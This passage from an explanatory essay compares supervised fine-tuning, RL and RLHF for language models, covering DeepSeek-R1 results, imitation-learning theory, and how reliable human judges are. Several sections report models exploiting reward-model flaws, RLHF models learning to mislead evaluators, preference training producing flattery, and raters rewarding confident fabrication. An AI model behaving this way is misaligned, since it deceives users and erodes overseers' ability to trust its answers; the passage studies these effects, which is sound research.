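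The table shows percentage scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
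| R1 Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions. Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics, but it had not yet had any RL, so the lower scores don't show that the demonstrations did harm. Imitating a few thousand solutions raised the base model's AIME score from about 16 percent to 59 percent. Later stages brought the AIME score above R1-Zero's, but the olympiad score stayed below R1-Zero's.

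Demonstrations also remained important where no program can check the answer. For tasks such as creative writing, DeepSeek used supervised data made with human annotators. It included scores from a preference-based reward model only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 RL steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Copying a better demonstrator

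DeepSeek then used R1's answers as demonstrations for other models. Training one model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and its simplest form is plain SFT. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training, without any RL. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that did not reason at length.

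DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, scoring the model's own answers. It compared the result with the distilled version, which was trained to copy another model's answers. The distilled version did better on every test, scoring 72.6 percent against 47.0 on AIME and 57.2 against 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Models wrote the training answers in both cases, so the two methods differed in the training signal and in which model wrote the answers.

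A weak demonstrator is therefore a separate problem from a weak method. If the people writing answers aren't good enough, SFT may still work well with answers from a better writer. RL still has a role, since DeepSeek used it to produce the teacher, R1, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored below R1's 79.8 percent.

The success also seems to conflict with the finding by Gudibande and colleagues that copying ChatGPT improved a model's style but not its abilities, but the demonstrations were very different. R1's set has about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times as many as the largest set Gudibande and colleagues used. Three quarters of its examples show a long chain of reasoning that ended in a correct answer, while the ChatGPT conversations mostly contained finished replies. The base models trained on R1's set were also newer, and nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

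### Does RL generalise better?

Several studies have compared SFT and RL on problems unlike those in the training data. The best known is by Chu and colleagues (2025), who used an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to the summary in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they concluded that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, while models trained with RL learn reasoning that carries over to new cases. The same summary describes Med-RLVR, a 2025 study of medical multiple-choice questions in which the RL model was 8 points more accurate than the SFT model on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Reasoning Before Translation* itself found that RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts.

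*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many such comparisons were unfair to SFT. For instance, Chu and colleagues trained only briefly, and other researchers used demonstrations of uneven quality or small, early base models. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, when the training data suit it. The objection seems strong, because most of these studies changed the signal and the source of the answers at the same time, and poor demonstrations would make SFT look bad however good the method is.

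Developers can also combine the two methods, using SFT first and then RL. *RLSR* (2025) compared this combination with SFT alone and RL alone on three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a "supervised reward" for RL. On two tests of open-ended answers, the combination beat SFT alone for every model and both training sets. On classification tasks, RL alone did about as well as the combination or somewhat better, winning on 9 to 12 of 18 benchmarks, but models trained with both generally wrote better answers.

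### How small errors compound

There is also a theoretical reason why copying even an excellent demonstrator can fail. Suppose a model learns to steer a car by watching a perfect driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge of the road. When the model drifts a little, it reaches positions the driver was never in, where it is more likely to make another mistake. A language model can drift in a similar way because each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, it writes the fourth line as a continuation of text that no correct solution contains.

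Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound on this damage. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the learner errs at a step in situations that the expert would encounter. If every step costs between 0 and 1, then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

If an answer has 100 steps, the error rate is one in a thousand, and each error spoils only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake spoils about 4.9 steps on average, which is within about a factor of two of the bound. In an answer ten times as long, with 1,000 steps, the same learner spoils about 368 steps, or about 75 times as many.

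The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, called DAgger, has the learner act for itself and then asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached. These new examples go into the training set, and the learner trains again on all of it. If errors under these conditions also occur at rate ε, the extra cost is at most

u · T · ε

where u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of two steps, the damage in the 100-step example falls to at most 0.2. The model still learns by copying, and no one scores anything. The improvement comes entirely from copying in situations that the learner itself gets into.

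### When the gap disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the T² in the bound depends on how one trains and measures the learner. Under the right conditions, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. Researchers had for years taken the T² as a basic defect of imitation.

Four conditions have to hold. The learner must minimise the logarithmic loss, which SFT does. Some setting of its parameters must reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that evidence from one step helps with the others. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the answer is, as it does when a correct final answer earns one point.

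The logarithmic loss helps because it measures the probability of a whole demonstration. An expert who always acts the same way in the same situation is the simplest case. With enough demonstrations, the chance that the learner departs from such an expert anywhere in the answer becomes small, however many steps there are. The guaranteed loss of reward is then proportional to

R · log N / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate behaviours that the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The older analysis had an additional factor for the number of steps, so for a 1,000-step answer its guarantee was a thousand times weaker. Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the learner, asking the expert about the learner's own situations can't improve on this in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated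 walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. Their small language experiments mostly agreed, though less neatly.

Human demonstrators often do not meet these conditions. If a writer can look things up or knows facts the model has never seen, there may be no setting of the model's parameters that reproduces the writer. People also answer the same question differently on different days, and for such experts the general guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. A further assumption is that the learner wants to match the recorded expert, which excludes demonstrations that contain mistakes.

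### Demonstrators who make occasional mistakes

In practice, models often learn better when a teacher corrects their own answers than when they copy finished ones. The theory of Foster and colleagues doesn't explain this. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that imperfect teachers are the reason. In their model, each recorded step comes from a good expert with probability 1 − η and from random noise with probability η, and the learner tries to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

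A learner that only has recordings then needs an amount of data that grows in the worst case like

(1 − η)^−(H+2)

where H is the number of steps. If one step in a hundred is noise, this factor is about 2.8 for a 100-step answer and about 24,000 for a 1,000-step answer. Only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps contains no error. The learner therefore hardly ever sees what the good expert would do late in an answer that has gone well so far, and this remains a problem even if it knows exactly how the noise works.

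The amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially with answer length if the learner writes its own answers and asks the noisy expert for the next step at each point, because an error in the expert's advice then doesn't alter the answer being written. In general, the amount still grows polynomially. It needn't grow at all if the good expert always gives the same answer and the noise is neither too strong nor too concentrated on particular wrong steps.

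Language model developers use a similar procedure called on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, the teacher model gives probabilities for the next token at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student still learns by imitation, even though it writes the answers itself. With a human teacher this would be very slow, since someone would have to say how they would continue from every point in every answer.

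Sriraman and colleagues tested their theory on small models that added 31 numbers and kept only the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, models trained with SFT learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20 percent chance of going wrong at each token, and stayed wrong afterwards, models trained with SFT learned nothing even after more than a million examples. Standard on-policy distillation also failed. Only the researchers' own variants succeeded, mainly differing from the standard method by having the student always write its most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

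On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student model with 270 million parameters learned from a teacher model with about a billion. Every method that used the student's own answers beat SFT, even when the teacher worked normally. When the teacher was so noisy that it got every problem wrong, only one of the new variants still learned anything useful. Human writers are far more reliable than that, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much harm ordinary mistakes in demonstrations do. However, they show that training on the student's own answers is not enough when the teacher is very noisy.

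### What imitation can remove before RL begins

Many developers use SFT to prepare a model for RL, and here imitation can cause a different problem. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that a model fitted to too few demonstrations may never try some of the things the demonstrator would do. They say that a model covers the demonstrator's actions if, in every situation s and for every action a,

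π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_β(a | s)

Here π is the model's probability of the action, π_β is the demonstrator's, and γ is a number greater than zero. If γ is 0.1, the model may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action.

If a demonstrator uses an unusual but effective method for one problem in ten, there is a 59 percent chance that it never appears in five demonstrations of that kind of problem. A learner that copies the observed frequencies then gives the method a probability of zero. RL can't reward a method that the model never tries, and Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks no number of further attempts makes up for the missing method.

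They propose that the learner should give some probability to methods it hasn't seen demonstrated. If it starts with no preference between two methods and sees one of them five times out of five, the standard calculation still gives the other a probability of one in seven. This spreads the model's choices where demonstrations are scarce and leaves them nearly unchanged where there are plenty. In simulated and real robot tasks, models trained this way improved more under later RL than models trained by ordinary imitation, and performed no worse before RL.

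The proof applies to learners that keep a separate count for every situation, and the experiments don't include language models. A language model never gives any token a probability of zero, and it begins fine-tuning with a wide range of habits from pretraining. The likely harm is that SFT makes useful approaches so rare that they don't appear in the 16 or so answers that RL compares. DeepSeek had a similar concern when it skipped SFT for R1-Zero. Its later results don't settle whether the concern was justified, since R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and much lower on the other.

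### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

If RL can only reward what a model already does occasionally, the base model may limit it just as the demonstrator may limit imitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k answers is correct.

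Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 5 percent chance per attempt, and that after RL it can solve only 60 of them, each with a 70 percent chance. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 on average and the trained model solves 42. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all of its 80, while the trained model solves 60.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every family of models they tested on mathematics, and similar results in programming and in problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained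 models' solutions. The researchers concluded that current RL makes good answers more frequent but doesn't produce new kinds of reasoning, whereas distillation can, because it brings in solutions from another model.

To check whether the base models had simply guessed the right numbers, the team read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that a model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, because the code has to pass a series of tests.

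DeepSeek partly agrees. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's success to a base model that could already produce plausible solutions, from which RL picked out the good ones. The company's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve results on AIME. On this view, pretraining set R1-Zero's limit, and removing the demonstrations didn't change that.

Other results point the other way. In *Beyond Human Data*, the model trained on its own filtered solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts Singh and colleagues tried, though its lead was usually largest with a single attempt and might have vanished with enough attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues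 limit their own conclusion to the methods of the time and think longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change it.

The distinction between adding an ability and bringing it out also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it finds the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model finds the whole solution about 35 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would have seen it produce the full solution. Benchmarks on which the base model succeeds within a few hundred attempts contain few problems of this kind, so they can't show how much RL might improve results on longer ones.

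## Are people more reliable as judges than as writers?

The case for replacing written answers with comparisons depends on people being more reliable as judges than as writers. "Reliable" can mean that judges agree with each other, that the answer they prefer really is better, or that they can still tell which answer is better when both are better than anything they could write.

In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues claim that human judges are consistent, though they qualify this with "arguably". They also remark that people who can't paint can still judge a painting, meaning that people can judge work they couldn't produce. Neither claim implies that the judgments track quality. A panel that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and it can apply its rule to answers far beyond its own ability, but its choices may have little to do with how good the answers are.

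Agreement alone puts only loose limits on how often judges are right. Suppose two equally good judges agree on 73 percent of comparisons. In the other 27 percent exactly one of them is right, so each is right in half of those, or 13.5 percent of the total. Where they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Each judge's accuracy could therefore be anything from 13.5 to 86.5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, a much narrower answer follows from

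agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

where a is the share of comparisons that each judge gets right. An agreement of 73 percent then means that judges who do better than chance are right about 84 percent of the time. So it matters a great deal whether judges make the same mistakes.

### How often judges agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, gives detailed figures. Labellers read Reddit posts and chose the better of two short summaries. They agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, and the InstructGPT contractors later agreed at about the same rate. Random choices would agree half the time, so 72 percent is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

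Agreement depended on how much the two summaries differed. The researchers agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time when they compared a human-written summary with one from a supervised model, but only about 65 percent of the time when both came from the same RL-trained model. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Many disagreements may therefore arise because one person overlooked something, although people who discuss a case may also just give in to each other.

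To get these figures, OpenAI gave labellers paid training, explained its own choices to them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. According to Stiennon and colleagues, an earlier project with less supervision produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought fairly poor. The agreement rates between labellers and researchers also leave out comparisons where either had no preference.

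Some of the remaining disagreement looks like random error. When the team took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. If each labeller and researcher were right about 83 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 92 percent of the time and would agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time, close to the observed 77. However, this calculation can't reveal a bias that labellers and researchers share.

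Higher agreement doesn't always make the data more useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping the labellers who agreed least with others didn't improve the reward model, and that low-confidence judgements were still worth including. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that this is because selecting for agreement favours comparisons with superficial differences. Labellers easily agree that a readable summary is better than a garbled one, for example, but a model that already writes readable summaries learns little from that comparison.

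People agree even less when both answers are good. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked six people to compare 100 pairs of news summaries, each with one by a freelance writer and one by an OpenAI model. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.32 when the judges decided which summary contained more facts, and only 0.07 when they decided which was better overall. Each judge fairly consistently preferred either the writers or the model, but they differed on which. All these figures come from work published between 2020 and 2023. Models have since become much better, so people may now find it harder to agree about their answers.

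### Comparing writing with judging

According to the Llama 2 paper, people's judgements vary less than their writing does. To test this, a researcher could have the same people write answers to a set of prompts and judge other answers to those prompts, then check both against an independent standard of quality. No study seems to have done this. It would be hard to do well, because two verdicts either match or don't, while two texts can be equally good with hardly a phrase in common. An agreement rate of 72 percent therefore has no direct counterpart for writing.

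*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI paper on summarising whole books, reports that labellers followed the same guidelines on what makes a good summary whether they were writing summaries or comparing them. This shared definition would make it easier to attribute a difference in consistency between writing and comparing to the task itself.

The closest thing to a direct test involves one freelance writer, hired by Zhang and colleagues, who also served as a judge. This writer mostly used new wording, and the passages copied from the articles averaged 2.5 words. The model's copied passages averaged 12.1 words, yet the writer preferred its summaries 57 percent of the time. The researchers think people may want different things from a summary when they write than when they judge, and that training on preferences may take advantage of this. But with only 100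 pairs, 57 percent could easily be chance.

Another result from the same study points against the Llama 2 claim. All six freelance writers paraphrased heavily without being told to, while the judges disagreed about whether they preferred that style to the model's. In this respect the writers were more consistent than the judges. But they were only similar in style, and the quality of their work could still have varied widely.

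### Model summaries against human ones

The main evidence that people can recognise better answers than they write is that they often prefer a model's answers to human ones. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate the short summaries that posters had added to about 123,000 Reddit posts, then applied RLHF with about 65,000 comparisons. When labellers compared a poster's summary with one from an RL-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, they preferred the model's summary 61 percent of the time. That figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters.

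An RL-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were longer than the posters', and labellers tended to like longer summaries, but even after a correction for length they preferred the model's summaries to the posters' about 65 percent of the time. They gave a perfect score of 7 to 45 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 23 percent of the human ones.

The labellers thought the model wrote better summaries than its demonstrators. But the demonstrators were ordinary Reddit users, while the labellers were trained contractors with detailed instructions on what makes a good summary. The result therefore doesn't show that the labellers could recognise better summaries than they could write. When the researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, other labellers preferred the edited version 84 percent of the time, so labellers could often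 improve on the summaries they were given.

Human-written summaries in news datasets could be even worse. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labellers gave the human-written summaries supplied with the dataset an average of 5.54 out of 7. They gave 6.23 to summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the article. Adjusting for the copied summaries' greater length lowered their score to 5.68, still slightly above the human-written ones.

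The researchers looked at 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the article's opening sentences to the reference summary. In 13 of them the summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written the reference summaries as bullet-point highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore do no better than one that copied the start of each article.

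Zhang and colleagues wanted a fairer human standard, so they hired writers on the freelance site Upwork and kept the best after a trial. They paid $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write. Crowd workers then rated the summaries. The figures for the references and the model are averages over two news datasets.

| Summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
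|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| OpenAI's Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

In direct comparisons, judges liked the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally well. Much of the model's apparent advantage over people therefore came from the poor quality of the references. Poor examples can also make a good model's summaries worse. When the researchers showed Instruct Davinci five reference summaries from one of the datasets before it wrote its own, the share of its summaries that were faithful to the article fell from 97 to 77 percent.

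Models may since have overtaken freelancers as well. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Pu and colleagues in which people preferred model-written summaries to those of freelance authors up to 84 percent of the time. If the judges were right, people can recognise summaries that are better than those paid writers produce. But all these studies measure quality by people's preferences, so they can't test whether the judgements are valid.

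### When checking is easier than doing

For some tasks, there is good reason to expect that people can judge answers they couldn't have produced, without relying on taste. Someone who can't solve a difficult Sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute by looking for repeated numbers. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this gap to explain why RLHF often works better than training a chat model directly on the comparisons. The advantage is puzzling at first, because all of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and the chat model's own answers can't add any. The researchers prove that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same model, if the reward model and the chat model can represent the same set of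 preferences.

In their experiments, they took models that had been through SFT on Reddit summaries and trained one copy with DPO on human comparisons. For a second copy, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to score 25 summaries that the copy wrote of each post. They then trained this copy with DPO, pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries of each post. Both copies took the same number of training steps, but the second had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain this, because in a related test, using nearly three times as many posts brought almost no further improvement.

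Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good summary takes a simpler rule than writing one, and that a model can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples. Training against the reward model then only has to search among ways of writing that score well under that rule. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but guiding someone through requires knowing which way to turn at every point. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the chat model picked out the best summary about as well as one the same size as the chat model.

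In one experiment, the researchers tried to eliminate the gap by having the models write two-word summaries, which are hardly more complicated to write than to judge. The reward model's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

Another experiment used ROUGE-L instead of the preferences. This score roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in one human-written summary. Calculating it requires the human-written summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it. Checking a summary is then as hard as writing one, and in this experiment the reward model brought no improvement.

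Many factual questions are closer to the ROUGE-L case than to Sudoku. If two answers give different dates for a minor battle, a judge has to know the date or look it up to tell which is right, just as a writer would. Comparing the answers saves little effort, though the judge does learn that at least one date is wrong.

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations and present theirs as the one with the least evidence against it. Their explanation concerns what a model can learn from a given set of judgements, so it doesn't show that the people who made those judgements were right. Both copies in the main experiment learned from comparisons, so the result can't show whether comparisons are better than written answers.

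### What judges overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which faults affect people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions, how-to guides and other texts, mostly written by models. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

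Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating the most, far more than factual errors or misrepresenting the source text. The workers agreed least about factual errors, which take much more effort to check than refusals. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

First impressions seem to have influenced the detailed ratings too. The researchers sometimes included an answer to a different prompt. Workers rated it lower than the other answer in more than 97 percent of these cases, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge accuracy regardless of the request.

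In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either with authority or with caution, without telling the workers. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. The workers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

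If judges trust confident answers too readily and mark refusals down heavily, training a model on their ratings rewards it for fabricating an answer when it lacks the information. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this alone doesn't show that the confident tone caused the higher ratings.

Length has a similar effect on people's judgments, and the effect can be stronger in a reward model trained on those judgments. In the editing experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the improved summary 84 percent of the time overall, but only 76 percent of the time when the improvement had made it shorter. The larger reward model preferred the improved summary 83 percent of the time overall and 63 percent when it was shorter.

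Hosking and colleagues cite two other studies from 2023 that found related problems. In one, by Kabir and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. In the other, Sharma and colleagues found that training a model towards people's preferences can make it flatter users rather than tell them the truth.

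None of this shows that people are more accurate when they write. Crowd workers judged about 7 percent of the freelancers' summaries unfaithful, even though the freelancers had the article in front of them. Crowd workers also tend to miss such errors, so the true rate may be higher. To find out whether people are more accurate as writers or as judges, someone would have to count the factual mistakes that the same people make in each role.

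### How training exploits judges' mistakes

Even so, RL can amplify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem but gives ten different wrong answers equally often. A judge spots nine of them and accepts the tenth. RL rewards only the tenth, so the model soon gives that answer nearly every time. The judge used to catch 90 percent of the wrong answers and now catches almost none, despite being no worse at judging. Copying demonstrations doesn't amplify a writer's mistakes in this way, because they haven't been filtered to keep only the convincing ones.

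In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect after standard RLHF that nobody had designed to mislead anyone. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and compared the verdicts with the known answers. The tasks were difficult questions about a text (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS).

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percent on QuALITY and by 18.3 percent on APPS. This is strong evidence against relying on quick judgements of difficult work. It is weaker evidence about short summaries, where the judge has time to read the whole source.

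Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of the same process in the tone of answers. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Cohere's Command model, which was trained on preference scores without on-policy RL, sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

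### Ways of improving the judgements

Supporters of comparisons can reply that many of these judges were hurried crowd workers and that better judging is possible. Hosking and colleagues suggest selecting trained, motivated annotators or combining several people's views. The work on Reddit summaries shows that training and regular feedback can bring labellers into fairly good agreement with the researchers, but the labellers may also pick up the researchers' blind spots in the process.

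As with writers, a vote among judges cancels only the mistakes that differ from judge to judge. If each of 25 judges has a 60 percent chance of accepting a confident wrong answer, the majority accepts it about 85 percent of the time.

Another remedy is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that judges apply one at a time. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had labellers score coverage, accuracy and coherence separately. A summary that contained even a minor detail that wasn't in the post could get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. A rule like this makes judges take invented details seriously, but they can still miss them, because the workers misled by a confident tone were already answering a direct yes-or-no question about factual errors.

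The order in which judges do things can also help. The labellers had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post.

Stiennon and colleagues propose training AI systems to help people evaluate work they can't easily assess. Wen and colleagues also call for more research on assisting judges. An assistant might look for errors in a program or find the passage that supports a claim. It would have to be reliable too, and training it on the approval of the same hurried judges could give it the same faults.

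Automatic checks, like those DeepSeek used for mathematics and code, are more valid than a quick opinion, as long as the tests cover what matters. They are of little use for essays or letters, and the Llama 2 paper's claim was about writing.

Most of these improvements would also help writers. A specialist with sources and time writes better demonstrations than a hurried contractor, just as the freelancers wrote better summaries than those in the news datasets. A fair comparison would therefore match careful judges with equally careful writers, but most published results come from comparing trained judges with whatever human text was already available.

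### What a written answer and a comparison are worth

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. If the judge is right a share a of the time and both answers were equally likely to be better, the information about which one really is better comes to

1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

bits. For a judge who is right 84 percent of the time, this is about 0.37. Rankings give more. There are 362,880 ways to put nine answers in order, so a ranking of nine holds at most about 18.5 bits. That is roughly half of what the 36 comparisons in it would suggest, because many of them follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to ask about A and C.

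A written answer contains far more information than a comparison. A 50-word summary has roughly 65 tokens. If its perplexity is 7, about the median for human-written answers under the smaller Llama model mentioned earlier, each token carries about 2.8 bits and the whole summary about 180. However, much of this information concerns the writer's choice of words, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish word choice from facts. All the information in a comparison concerns which answer the judge thought better.

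Comparing answers is quicker than writing them, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Labellers spent thousands of hours making the 65,000 comparisons in the training set for the Reddit summaries. If the total was between 2,000 and 5,000 hours, each comparison took about two to five minutes. At that speed, a labeller could make between three and eight comparisons in the time a freelancer needed to write one news summary. This estimate is rough because the texts were different and the labellers also had to write down their first interpretations.

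Extra comparisons also brought diminishing returns. Each time Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 gained only a little over three points.

The most informative experiment would have labellers spend equal time writing careful demonstrations and comparing answers, then train a model on each set of data. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but decided it would be prohibitively expensive. Their supervised models learned from Reddit users' own summaries instead, so the result of 61 percent against 43 percent doesn't show which use of the labellers' time would have produced the better model.

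They expect learning from comparisons to have the greatest advantage on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time. That is plausible when the result is easy to check. When the result is hard to check, as with the programming problems that people had only minutes to assess, judging it well may also take a lot of skill or time.

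## Why imitating better-informed writers could teach a model to guess

An accurate, well-written answer can still be a bad example for a model if the writer knew something the model doesn't. OpenAI (2022) made this argument briefly in the post that launched ChatGPT, as one reason why the chatbot's plausible but wrong answers were hard to fix. It said that supervised training misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", but the person writing the example answer knows different things.

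Suppose the prompt asks when a minor poet died. A writer who has just looked up the year should state it, but a model that has never seen the year should say it doesn't know. SFT trains the model to give the writer's reply whether or not it has seen the year.

### What a perfect imitator does with a gap in its knowledge

Write x for the prompt, a for the answer and h for something the writer knows and the model doesn't, such as the year of the poet's death. The SFT loss is smallest when the model gives each answer the probability that a writer would give it, judged only from the prompt and what the model has learned. That probability is

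p(a | x) = Σₕ P(a | x, h) · P(h | x)

where the sum runs over every possible value of h. P(h | x) is how likely each value is on the model's evidence, and P(a | x, h) is how likely a writer who knows that value is to give answer a.

A perfect imitator would produce the same answers as a procedure that draws a value of h at random from P(h | x) and then writes what someone who knew that value would write. That is, the imitator guesses the missing fact and writes as if it had looked it up.

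Suppose that, on the evidence available to the model, 1871 has a 40 percent chance of being the right year, 1868 and 1874 have a 30 percent chance each, and writers always state the year without hedging. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs the three years in those proportions, and its answer matches the right year with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. At a temperature near zero, it always outputs 1871 and is right 40 percent of the time. Its answers never express uncertainty at either temperature, because the writers' answers never did.

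Scoring the answers would instead teach the model to abstain when it is too unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0. A best guess that is 40 percent likely to be right then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, and a random draw earns −0.32, so the model does best by abstaining. It should answer only when its best guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses c points instead, the threshold is c / (1 + c), so with a penalty of 3 points the model should answer only above 75 percent.

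The model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, but a user who asks the question once sees only a single year, stated as fact. Anyone who asked twenty times at an ordinary sampling temperature would see several different years and could conclude that the model was guessing.

Training on writers who sometimes admit ignorance helps only a little. Suppose the writers know the answers to 90 of 100 questions and say "I don't know" to the other 10, while the model knows only 50 answers, all of them among the writers' 90. Even if the model learns to abstain on exactly the 10 questions the writers couldn't answer, it still guesses on the other 40 that it doesn't know. Similarly, the model learns to ask for clarification as often as the writers did, even if it needs far more help than they do to understand what a user means.

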